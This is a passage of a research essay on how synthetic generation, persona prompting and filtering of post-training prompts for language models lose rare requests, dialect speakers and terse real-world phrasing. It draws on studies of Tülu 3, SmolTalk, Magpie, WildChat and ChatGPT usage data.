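A model can also reproduce prompts from its reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues took 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained to reason with this method, and found some of its training questions word for word. Training had made the model more likely to produce many of the questions, a few of them by a factor of about a million. The team can't fully explain this, since reinforcement learning rewards good answers rather than repeating questions. They also found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text had appeared earlier in training, so some of the learning may have happened before post-training.

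These results strongly support the view that Magpie's requests are second-hand, although many of the generated prompts were not copies. They also show that the requests can pass to another model. Barbero and colleagues trained a fresh copy of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples, and on most benchmarks it performed about as well as a copy trained on the original set. They conclude that training on another model's output partly amounts to training on that model's data.

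If a company trained its model on prompts from millions of customers, a developer with no users might represent real needs better with second-hand requests from that model than with 175 tasks from one laboratory. But the developer can't check whose requests they were, and the model may not reproduce them in their original proportions.

### How rare requests thin out

Suppose that people bring three needs to a chatbot, with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. A model has learned these shares exactly, and a developer uses it to write new prompts. The developer will usually set a temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely options. At a temperature of 1, it follows the probabilities it learned. Developers often choose a lower value because the text is more coherent. If temperature $T$ acted on whole needs, a need with share $p_i$ would have a new share of

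$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises each share to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and scales the results to add up to 100%. The table also shows a second round, in which a new model trained on the first synthetic set writes another at the same temperature.

| | Most common need | Second need | Rarest need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 90% | 9% | 1% |
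| First synthetic set | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.16% |
| Second synthetic set | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

In a set of a million prompts, the number expressing the rarest need would fall from 10,000 to about 1,550, and then to about 100. This could happen even if none of the prompts were wrong or badly written.

Real sampling is more complicated, because a model chooses one token at a time and temperature acts on each choice separately. A request that results from seven choices between two equally likely words has a share of about 0.8%, and lowering the temperature doesn't change that share because the two words stay equally likely. A request that depends on one unlikely word, such as the name of an uncommon illness, loses much of its share. The loss therefore depends on how people phrase a need as well as on how many people have it.

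Other settings can remove rare requests entirely. With a top-p value of 0.95, the model samples only from the most likely options whose probabilities together reach 95%. If this applied to the three needs, the first two would reach 99%, so the third would never appear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that low temperatures and very small top-p values cut rare events out of the generated text, which then becomes the next model's training data.

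Even at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, some requests go missing by chance. A request that makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts has a 61% chance of not appearing in a set of 50,000. The next model trained on that set can then write the request only if it learned about the need elsewhere, such as in pre-training.

Barbero and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and still recovered the training set unevenly. Examples that appeared in many versions, such as variations on one reasoning problem, seemed more likely to reappear. The model they trained on generated examples scored 50% on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, compared with 66% for the copy trained on the original data. They suspect that the generated set had too few prompts of this kind, which make up only about 3% of the Tülu 3 mix from which OLMo 2's set derives. But they had also filtered the generated examples, and the new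 set had about a third fewer tokens, so the shortage of these prompts may not fully explain the lower score.

Researchers call the longer-term effect model collapse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained models repeatedly on model-written data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished an early stage, in which rare events disappear, from a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. An average over all requests could hide the early stage, because the common requests remain.

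The loss can be worse for minorities. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which such feedback loops disproportionately damaged the representation of minority groups. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument by Jarvis and colleagues (2026) that marginalised communities and speakers of languages with little training data may experience collapse earlier and more severely. Their argument follows from the arithmetic above, since these groups' requests are often the rare ones.

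The size of the effect is harder to judge for post-training prompts. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated collapse in a language model with only 125 million parameters, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse. Experiments with simple statistical models and image generators have shown that keeping the earlier real and synthetic data prevents complete collapse. The Tülu and Olmo recipes resemble this safer arrangement because they mix human prompts with synthetic ones and start from a pre-trained model. Even if they avoid complete collapse, they can still lose some rare requests.

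Using several models to write the prompts may help, but only if the models differ. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes research in which different models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts.

### Whether personas bring rare requests back

A developer could try to counter this loss by listing people whose requests are rare and having the model write prompts for each of them. This works only if the list includes those people and the model portrays them accurately.

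Models don't produce a balanced set of personas on their own. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated 743,010 detailed personas. In early attempts, typical Swiss personas were watchmakers or software engineers, and too many personas from Eastern Europe and Asia worked in agriculture. The team corrected this by drawing each persona's job from a list of 575 without regard to country. This removes the stereotype but gives every country the same mix of jobs, which isn't realistic either. The collection also leaves out anyone under 18 or over 80, and people who aren't confident with technology are still a minority in it.

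Official statistics offer a firmer basis for personas. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million personas designed to match the distributions in the US census. NVIDIA has also published a Korean collection, and *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) examined a million of its records by sex, age and province. Outsiders can make such checks because governments publish the figures. But no census records what people would ask a chatbot, so a collection can include the right number of 70-year-old women in each province and still lead to prompts that differ from what those women would ask.

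*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that the available datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people, so the model has to fill in the missing details. In its tests, with about a million personas and more than 500 questions, bias increased when models wrote more of the persona. *DeepPersona* takes its list of human attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. This may make the personas more lifelike, but it means that existing users help determine what an imagined person can be like.

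In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models portray different groups. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles as people from 15 groups, which combined gender with race or ethnicity. For each group, they counted the words that appeared significantly more often than in descriptions of white people or men, and measured how much the texts varied in meaning. The models did worst with nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas, whose texts had more of these distinctive words and varied less in meaning.

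Descriptions of Black women featured "strength" and "resilience", those of Middle Eastern men "faith" and "hospitality", those of nonbinary people "gender" and "identity", and those of white men "beer" and "computer". Although all the instructions were in English, about 10% of the texts for Hispanic personas were mainly in another language, compared with less than 1% for other groups.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Lutz and colleagues told one OLMo 2 model to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none when they presented the same identity as answers in an interview. Using surnames instead of ethnic labels also reduced stereotyping, though the models sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as French. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the smallest OLMo 2 model did best overall.

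This study covers only race and gender, in English and using American categories. It examines how models describe people, not what requests they write for them. But a prompt generator relies on the same associations. If a model connects Middle Eastern men with faith and hospitality, it will probably give them too many questions about religion and family meals and too few about tax returns. Adding more personas of the same kind would increase the imbalance.

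Researchers often don't discuss whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. Only 22 of them (35%) discussed representativeness in the main text, and 27 (43%) targeted an undefined general population. Gender appeared as an attribute in 25 studies, but disability, language and economic status appeared in only five each. Most of these studies used personas to test or personalise models, so the figures don't describe training sets directly, but they suggest that a developer who borrows a published persona collection may not find out whom it represents.

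### Asking for what no log contains

Rare requests become rarer when the model's probabilities determine the subject of each prompt, but the developer can choose the subjects instead. In the example with three needs, a developer who asks for 10,000 prompts about the rarest one will get roughly 10,000 at any temperature. Xu and colleagues steered Magpie this way by telling the model that it was a chatbot for mathematics or for Chinese speakers.

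Generators have an advantage over logs because they can produce kinds of requests that no log contains. WildChat only has requests from people who visited its site, and reweighting can't add requests from anyone else. A developer can generate 2,000 questions in Tamil about disputed inheritances even if every public log has none. Doan and colleagues planned their coverage to include personas from 177 countries and conversations in 85 languages.

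Their method also shows how prompts can represent a wide range of people without widening the range of needs. It rewrites the user's messages from an existing conversation in the persona's style but keeps the request the same. WildChat supplied 58% of the conversations, so a persona from Haiti may ask, in Haitian Creole, for something that a WildChat user wanted in 2023. This helps teach a model to handle more languages and ways of writing, but it doesn't show what people in Haiti would have asked.

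A developer can ask a model for a missing kind of request only if they know that it exists, and they often need to know a good deal about it. For example, inheritance law in India depends partly on a family's religion, and many Tamils in northern Sri Lanka have their own customary law. A model given only the words "Tamil" and "inheritance" may write 2,000 versions of the most familiar case, because rare requests can become rarer within a category as well as between categories. A lawyer in Jaffna could list the disputes that clients bring, and the model could then write many versions of each.

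## How filtering removes requests

Even if a lawyer in Jaffna lists the disputes and a model turns them into prompts, some of those prompts may never be used in training. Developers filter human and synthetic prompts, and a filter can remove the same people's requests from both.

Developers have good reasons to filter chat logs, which contain abuse, copied templates and bulk requests from software. People also paste in names, addresses and medical histories that a trained model might later repeat. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar reasons for filtering web text, including noise, repetition, toxicity and personal information. Synthetic prompts need checking too, since some tasks that models write aren't valid.

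The effect on the training mix depends on which prompts pass. Let $a_g$ be the fraction of prompts of kind $g$ that pass a filter. A kind with share $p_g$ before filtering then has a new share of

$$p'_g=\frac{p_g\,a_g}{\sum_h p_h\,a_h}.$$

A filter that removes half of every kind of request leaves each kind's share of the dataset unchanged, but small differences in pass rates can build up over several filters. If one group's prompts pass each of four independent filters 95% of the time and another group's pass 80% of the time, 81% of the first group's prompts survive all four, compared with 41% of the second's.

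### From 1.92 million conversations to 29,000 prompts

Zhu and colleagues based their synthetic dataset on human prompts they call RealQuestions. They started with 1.92 million conversations from seven collections and discarded those that were incomplete or not in English. They also removed near-duplicates, as well as prompts similar to those in two benchmarks, to avoid training on test questions. This left 690,000 conversations.

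An English-only filter can also remove some English. Language-identification software scores how likely a text is to be English, and developers usually discard anything that scores below a chosen threshold. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that this can exclude non-standard and minority varieties of English, though it bases the warning on a hypothetical case. A message that mixes English and Tamil could be removed in a similar way.

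Zhu and colleagues removed near-duplicates by grouping prompts whose similarity in meaning was above 0.85. They kept one prompt from each group and every prompt that didn't fit into a group. This reduces the weight of common requests and can increase the weight of rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with a resignation letter and 20 people ask about 20 different rare illnesses. If the resignation requests all fall into one group, the filtered set contains one of them and all 20 questions about illnesses.

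Deduplication reduces spam by turning a template that someone submitted thousands of times into one prompt. But it also discards information about how many people need something, and it may merge requests that need different answers, such as one about appealing a refused student visa and another about appealing a refused asylum claim.

Zhu and colleagues kept only the user's first message from each conversation, so they lost any explanation the user gave later. A model then checked whether each prompt asked for a specific output, needed knowledge of a particular field, had several parts, required problem-solving, involved creativity, demanded technical accuracy and related to the real world. Only 29,000 prompts, about 4% of those left after deduplication, met all seven criteria and went into RealQuestions.

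Many ordinary requests would fail this test. For example, someone who finds a lump in their neck and asks whether to see a doctor has an urgent question, but it doesn't require creativity or have several parts. Zhu and colleagues wanted challenging examples because they expected these to train a better model, and a representative sample would not have served that purpose.

About 45% of the model-written prompts that Zhu and colleagues generated met all seven criteria, more than ten times the proportion among the human prompts. This isn't surprising, because the generator's instructions included the criteria. But a developer who filtered a mixed pool to keep only prompts that met all seven would remove a much larger proportion of the human prompts.

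Some of the "human" prompts came from UltraChat, a model-written dataset that another table in the same paper lists as synthetic. UltraChat supplied about 208,000 conversations, roughly a tenth of the starting material. Its share of the final 29,000 could be higher if its prompts met the criteria more often than those written by people.

A label such as "human" often describes a whole collection, and later developers may copy it without checking who wrote each prompt. If a model wrote some of the prompts in the human set, comparisons with synthetic data become less reliable, because the two sets will probably look more alike than people's and models' requests really are. Recording who or what wrote each prompt, and whether a model later changed it, would avoid this problem.

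### Ratings of prompt quality

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) filtered the Tülu 3 SFT set and SmolTalk, a largely synthetic set of about 1.1 million examples. They had a Llama model rate each prompt from "very poor" to "excellent" for clarity, specificity and structure, and had models score the responses. Their first selection kept only "excellent" prompts with high-scoring responses. In single exchanges, the response had to score above the median for "excellent" prompts, while longer conversations needed full marks.

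The ratings differed greatly between tasks. The table gives them for Tülu 3.

| Task in Tülu 3 | "Excellent" | "Good" | Lower ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 71.2% | 21.8% | 7.0% |
| Creative writing | 46.1% | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| Information seeking | 33.9% | 36.2% | 29.9% |
| Advice seeking | 26.1% | 29.1% | 44.8% |
| Anything outside the named task types | 5.3% | 6.4% | 88.3% |

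A mathematics problem usually includes everything needed to solve it, whereas a person asking for advice may leave out details the model needs. The last row probably contains many meaningless fragments, but it may also include unusual requests that didn't fit the list of tasks. In SmolTalk, 48.3% of advice-seeking prompts were rated "excellent", almost twice the proportion in Tülu 3. Since models wrote most of SmolTalk, this may be another sign that such ratings favour model-written prompts, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

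In a trial with about 100,000 examples from each set, the first selection reduced information seeking to 12% of the mix, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. After the trained models did worse on some benchmarks, the team examined the balance of tasks and relaxed the rules for those whose share had fallen too far. For these tasks, it allowed "excellent" prompts with somewhat weaker responses and "good" prompts with especially strong ones. The final dataset, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3, and models trained on it did slightly better on average.

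This correction restored some of the missing tasks, but only with prompts whose writing the judge rated "good" or better. Almost 45% of the advice-seeking prompts in Tülu 3 fell below that rating and stayed out. If people who write less clearly also need advice on different subjects, adding more well-written advice requests won't restore those subjects.

The response scores made this worse for single exchanges, because low-rated prompts usually had low-scoring responses. Most responses to "excellent" prompts scored between 1 and 5, while most responses to "very poor" prompts scored between −11 and −7. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that unclear prompts lead to worse answers. A developer could keep such a prompt and commission a better answer, but this kind of filter discards both the prompt and the answer, so it can remove the requests that models most need to learn to handle.

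Other prompts were removed because the software couldn't process their ratings. This removed about 3% of the Tülu 3 examples, compared with 9% of the multilingual Aya prompts and 5.5% of the WildChat prompts. One set of mathematics problems lost about 12%, so language and the presence of real users don't fully explain the losses.

### Short, vague and non-standard wording

The rating criteria put short and vague prompts at a disadvantage. Djuhera and colleagues describe one prompt that lost marks partly because the user had typed "Jhonny" instead of "Johnny". Another prompt was vague and ungrammatical, but the user explained the request in later messages, and the conversation received full marks for its responses. When the team had a Qwen model rate samples of 30,000 examples, it gave "excellent" much more often than the original judge did.

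Such ratings plausibly remove more prompts from dialect speakers, people writing in a second language and people with limited literacy. The study didn't compare ratings between groups of writers, so it doesn't show this. A direct test would be to write the same requests in several kinds of English and compare how many of each pass the filter.

Tests of filters for web text provide some indirect evidence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* summarises older work, which found that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 more recent filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. It used a classifier to find web pages in this variety and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans.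 Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages.

The classifier's errors make this result harder to interpret. Three native speakers examined pages from another web collection and found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of those the classifier had labelled as such with at least 80% confidence. Many of the pages the speakers rejected were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so some of the filters may have been rejecting junk rather than dialect. In a separate test, most filters scored transcripts of real African American conversations higher than song lyrics or tweets, so the scores depend on genre and spelling as well as grammar.

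The models that score responses may also favour mainstream English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 of them on prompts and responses that software had translated into African American Language. The models chose the response marked as preferred in the original dataset about four percentage points less often than before translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

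One of the 17 was the model that Djuhera and colleagues used to score responses in single exchanges. Its drop was only two points and not statistically significant. It scored mainstream responses clearly higher than the machine-translated versions, with an effect size of 0.71, but the effect was only 0.05 for pairs of texts written by people, so the larger gap may reflect unnatural translations. These results give little reason to think TuluTalk's response scores penalised real dialect speakers, and they don't test the prompt ratings. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues tested second-language or low-literacy writing.

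### Safety filters

Safety filters can remove requests for help along with dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on their million synthetic prompts, and it flagged 4.32% of them. Five out of six flagged prompts were in the category "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial questions. Zhu and colleagues thought most of these needed a careful reader and weren't directly harmful, but they planned to remove potentially harmful content before releasing the dataset. If they removed everything flagged in this category, they would lose about 36,000 requests for advice.

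An earlier version of Llama Guard flagged 2.6% of the Tülu 3 examples, including one that Djuhera and colleagues describe as apparently harmless medical advice. In SmolTalk, the classifier flagged a request for help with programming a casino game as a non-violent crime. Djuhera and colleagues didn't use these labels to choose prompts for TuluTalk, but a developer who used them to filter out flagged examples would lose both.

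Lists of forbidden words are cruder, because they ignore how someone uses a word. Deas and colleagues examined C4, a large web collection, with and without its block list. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those their classifier labelled as African American Language. It partly worked as intended, since the native speakers found inappropriate and stereotyped text more often in the unfiltered version. Even after filtering, they judged 29% of the sampled texts inappropriate for a model to generate.

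Privacy filters that delete every chat prompt with personal details also remove many legitimate requests. A letter to a landlord may contain a name and address, and a question about a diagnosis may include a patient's history. Replacing the details with invented ones keeps more of these requests but doesn't remove all of the privacy risk.

### Tasks a program can check

Reinforcement learning adds another filter by selecting prompts whose answers can be tested automatically. This favours mathematics, code and precise instructions, and leaves few prompts about personal advice, ordinary writing or value conflicts.

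Developers have a practical reason to prefer prompts whose answers can be tested automatically. A good automatic test takes little compute and is harder to fool than a model used as a judge, which can reward an answer that sounds convincing but is wrong. This preference may help explain why WildChat supplies a much smaller share of Olmo 3 Think's prompts in reinforcement learning than in preference tuning. Another reason may be that the team designed the model for hard problems.

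A developer can make an open-ended request checkable by adding a rule, such as a 150-word limit on a letter to a sister. A program can then count the words, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the letter would help.

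## Differences in task and phrasing

Filters that favour checkable tasks and tidy wording affect both the tasks in a training set and their phrasing. The large open sets contain far more mathematics and code than people bring to a consumer chatbot, and far less advice and everyday writing. Synthetic prompts tend to be longer and more complete than the messages people type.

### What people ask ChatGPT

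Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, while programming made up a relatively small share.

OpenAI defines these topics broadly. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas and health or fitness questions. Seeking information includes questions about facts, products and recipes. Writing includes translation, summaries, personal messages, fiction and editing text the user supplies.

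OpenAI's Signals programme still uses the classifier instructions from that study, so it provides a rough update. Rijo reports from OpenAI's files that practical guidance made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026, and writing 21.4%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts information seeking at about one message in five. Together, the three topics therefore made up about 70%. Requests involving images and other media had grown from 2.0% in July 2024 to 8.8%.

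Some of the apparent fall from 80% to 70% may come from a change in method. OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 to a million messages and restated the earlier months, so the new series doesn't exactly match the old one, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Over the same period, requests for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Some technical requests have probably moved to business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, which the figures leave out. About three quarters of requests from free accounts had nothing to do with work, compared with 57.6% on the Go subscription.

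WildChat has a different mix again, with more programming and, because of a few heavy users, much more fiction. A developer who adds WildChat to a training set therefore adds real requests, but in different proportions from those of ChatGPT's users.

### What the training sets contain

Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model assign each example in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk to one of 12 task types. Tülu 3 was 36% mathematics, 25% information seeking and 15% coding, while SmolTalk was 23% mathematics and 13% coding. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10% of Tülu 3 and around 30% of SmolTalk. The table compares these figures with the two sources of real requests and with the prompts that Xu and colleagues generated from the larger Llama 3 model using the Magpie method.

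| Kind of request | ChatGPT, September 2026 | WildChat | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, ideas and writing | 49.5%, including tutoring | Fiction alone: 34% of English conversations | About 10% | About 30% | Most common after information |
| Seeking information | About 20% | No comparable figure | 25% | 20% | More than half |
| Mathematics and code | 4.6%, including data analysis | Programming alone: 14.5% (least active users) | 51% | 36% | Mathematics is less common than advice |

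Only the large differences in this table mean much, because the categories and units don't match. A student's request for an explanation of quadratic equations may count as practical guidance in OpenAI's scheme, under tutoring, and as mathematics in the other scheme. Signals classifies single messages, so a coding session with ten messages counts ten times, whereas Djuhera and colleagues gave each training example one label however long the conversation was.

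The gap in mathematics and code is too large for these differences to explain. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that tutoring made up roughly 10% of messages in the 2025 study. Even if all of that tutoring was in mathematics, adding it to the 13.5% for technical help in July 2024, a few months before Tülu 3 came out, gives about 24%, less than half of Tülu 3's 51%.

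The choice of categories could matter much more for Magpie. Xu and colleagues said their mix resembled what people ask for, yet its share of information requests is more than twice ChatGPT's. Their information label may cover some requests that OpenAI would call practical guidance. Over the whole period of the 2025 study, information made up 21.3% of requests and practical guidance 28.3%, together almost 50%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Magpie's mix may therefore be closer to what people ask ChatGPT than the table suggests.

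Two schemes can use the same label for different kinds of requests. Djuhera and colleagues give scientific fact-checking as an example of information seeking in Tülu 3. OpenAI's category also includes recipes and shopping. A training set could therefore match ChatGPT's share of information requests and still have few questions about shopping.

A higher proportion of real prompts doesn't guarantee a more realistic mix of tasks. Tülu 3 includes 100,000 WildChat prompts, while models wrote most of SmolTalk. Yet SmolTalk's shares of advice and mathematics are closer to ChatGPT's. Its developers generated prompts to train a small model that could hold a conversation. A developer's aim can affect the mix of tasks as much as whether people or models write the prompts.

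### Why a set might favour mathematics

Tülu 3's developers deliberately included a large share of mathematics. They first collected existing prompts, then used personas to generate more where they saw gaps in mathematics, coding, precise instructions and safety. Djuhera and colleagues say the resulting mix matches the developers' aim of improving structured reasoning and instruction-following.

Even a developer who cares only about ordinary users might include more mathematics than they ask for, because some skills take more examples to learn. Let $q_g$ be the share of users' requests that belong to kind $g$. Suppose that after training on $n_g$ examples of this kind, the model's error on it is $c_g/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $c_g$ is larger for harder skills. The developer has a fixed number of examples and wants to minimise the average error that users meet:

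$$\sum_g q_g\,\frac{c_g}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

At the best mix, moving one example from one kind to another brings no gain. This means that $q_g c_g\,n_g^{-3/2}$ has the same value for every kind, and so

$$n_g \propto (q_g\,c_g)^{2/3}.$$

Suppose half of all requests are for advice and 5% are for mathematics, but the model's error would be 30 times as large on mathematics as on advice if it had equal numbers of examples of each. The formula then gives mathematics about twice as many examples as advice, although people ask for advice ten times as often.

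The same formula gives rare requests more than their proportional share. If two kinds of request are equally hard and make up 99% and 1% of the total, the rarer kind should get about 4.5% of the examples. This is because the first few examples of a kind reduce the error more than a few extra examples of something the model has already trained on thousands of times.

The formula leaves out transfer between skills. If practicing mathematics improves reasoning in general, that could justify including even more of it. The formula also depends on the developer's estimate of $q_g$. If the developer doesn't know about a kind of request, its estimated share is zero and the formula assigns it no examples.

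A mismatch with real use is therefore a mistake only if the developer treats the set as a sample of users' needs, or assumes without checking that the model already gives good advice. The 36% figure does not show whether either applies to a given model.

### Full sentences and single words

Two studies from 2026 directly compare the wording of real and synthetic questions. Both are about evaluating retrieval systems, which search documents and pass the results to a language model to write an answer. Neither involves alignment training, so they don't show how the differences in wording would affect a chat model trained on synthetic questions.

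Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, examined a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships, syllabi and administrative procedures at the Warsaw University of Technology's Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science. They used Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, to generate 1,851 questions from 165 of the faculty's web pages and documents. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

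The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. A typical synthetic question asked which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?"

The subjects differed as well. The researchers worked out a set of categories from the students' questions and then applied it to both sets.

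| Subject | Students' questions | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedules | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | None |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Gemini Notebook spread its synthetic questions widely across the documents, whereas student questions often concerned the same few. Of the student questions that could be answered from a single page, the academic calendar alone contained the answers to a quarter, and three pages contained the answers to 44.4%. The three most used pages in the synthetic set accounted for only 15.1% of its questions.

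Generating prompts from documents can make rare requests more common, whereas sampling from a model's own probabilities makes them rarer. Here, thesis procedures made up about five times as large a share of the synthetic prompts as of real student questions, which would help the few students who need them. But the documents determined which subjects gained, so a single page that everyone consults may yield only a handful of questions.

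Almost half of the students' questions (157 of 322) had no single page that could answer them. Some needed live data, some depended on the student's own circumstances, and others were too ambiguous to match to a document. Every synthetic question had an answer in the documents because Gemini Notebook had generated it from one of them. A test of only these questions can't show whether the chatbot asks for more detail, declines or refers the student to staff when it should.

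More synthetic questions did not close the gap in subject matter with the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 questions from the synthetic set to match the 165 student questions that a page could answer. They measured differences in subject with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The samples differed from the full synthetic set by about 0.016, while the full set differed from the students' questions by 0.203.

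A sample of 165 questions also covered 93% of the subjects in the full synthetic set, so the other 1,686 mostly added more documents. This suggests that the same tool with the same settings would keep producing much the same mix, though the researchers didn't generate a larger set to test that.

The choice of questions strongly affected the test results. Three versions of the search software put the right page among their top five results for 82–90% of the synthetic questions, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as high as the best version.

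The version that scored highest on synthetic questions searched both by meaning and for exact keywords. On the students' questions, it found three fewer correct pages out of 165 than the same software searching by meaning alone, and took 2.70 seconds per question instead of 1.57. Three pages are too few to show that the combined search is worse, but it no longer had the advantage it showed on the long synthetic questions. A developer who relied on those questions would have chosen the slower system for no benefit.

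The students wrote their questions in a survey, not while using the chatbot. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write less in a survey, which would exaggerate the difference in length. They also tested only one generator and did not ask it for shorter questions.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, took 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. GPT-5.2 then wrote 1,000 queries based on the articles, using real queries as examples of style. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of these twice, once as a short string of keywords and once as a conversational question.

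| | Real queries | Written by GPT-5.2 | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two or three words | 18.5% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |

Showing GPT-5.2 real queries didn't make it write like the encyclopedia's users. One real query was just the Danish for "human anatomy". A synthetic one was a yes-or-no question, with a brief justification required, about whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting. The other instructions, which required every query to make sense on its own and listed question types to use, probably counteracted the examples.

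The keyword version shows why matching the average length isn't enough. Its queries are on average only half a word shorter than the real ones, but 88% of them have 4 to 15 words, compared with 66% of the real ones. It has almost no one-word or long queries.

Hussain and Nielbo also argue that synthetic queries exaggerate the need for a compute-intensive step in which a language model expands the query before the search. They say the synthetic sets imply that over 90% of queries need this step, compared with 27.8% of real ones. These figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which a search using less compute found no article, while the 90% appears to come from how often the expanded search succeeded. By the first measure, the synthetic sets range from about 21% to 38%, on both sides of the real figure.

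The comparison of the gains is sounder. Searching with a hypothetical answer written by a model, instead of using the simpler search, raised the share of queries with at least one article by 14.2 percentage points for real queries and 32.9 points for the keyword rewrites. A developer who tested on synthetic queries of that kind would therefore overestimate how much the extra step helps users.

People may also write differently to a chatbot than in an encyclopedia's search box. Chatbot users who want help with an email often paste in all of it, so some real prompts are far longer than any query in these logs. The 8.8% figure describes one Danish reference work and shouldn't be a target for chat training.

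### Requests that arrive in pieces

A person with a broken boiler may type "boiler letter landlord", read the draft, and then add "shorter", followed by "say its been 3 weeks". These messages are terse, vague and carelessly spelled, and the important fact comes last. A generator told to write a complete prompt would more likely ask for a short, polite letter to a landlord about a boiler that has been broken for three weeks. Only the person's messages give the model practice in working out what someone wants.

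The evidence is strongest for terse requests, which the Polish and Danish researchers counted directly. The Polish results offer some support for vague ones, because some of the questions without a suitable page were too ambiguous to place. Djuhera and colleagues found that more than 80% of the prompts in both Tülu 3 and SmolTalk were rated "good" or "excellent" for their wording, and only about 10% "poor" or "very poor". Both sets also include human prompts, so the ratings reflect selection and subject matter as well as who wrote the prompts.

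There is much less evidence on misspelt requests. Neither retrieval study reports how many queries contained spelling mistakes, and a query that isn't well-formed may still be spelt correctly. Synthetic prompts probably contain fewer spelling mistakes than real ones, because models usually spell correctly unless someone asks for errors.

Few requests in Tülu 3 are made over several turns, since 95% of its examples consist of one prompt and one response. It has almost no multi-turn conversations about mathematics and few about coding or information. It therefore has few examples like that of a student who follows a solution up to the third line and then asks "why minus?"

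About 70% of SmolTalk's examples have several turns. Many of the conversations come from an extended version of the Magpie method, which generates three turns for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. In those conversations, a model wrote the user's follow-ups, as in a user simulator. These follow-ups may not reflect the habits of real users, who change their minds, repeat themselves or mention a crucial fact only after the first answer has gone wrong.

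Keeping whole conversations preserves some of this behaviour, because later messages often explain an unclear first one. A developer who keeps only the first message, as Zhu and colleagues did, may be left with a prompt that looks worthless.

Incomplete requests also call for different responses. A good reply to "Timetable?" might ask which course the student is taking. If every prompt in a training set already names the course, asking would only waste the student's time, so the set will contain few examples of a model asking for missing details.

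## Languages and dialects

More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages. English makes up a much larger share of open training sets, especially those with many model-written prompts.

| Prompt set | Who wrote the prompts | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian |
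|---|---|---|---|---|---|
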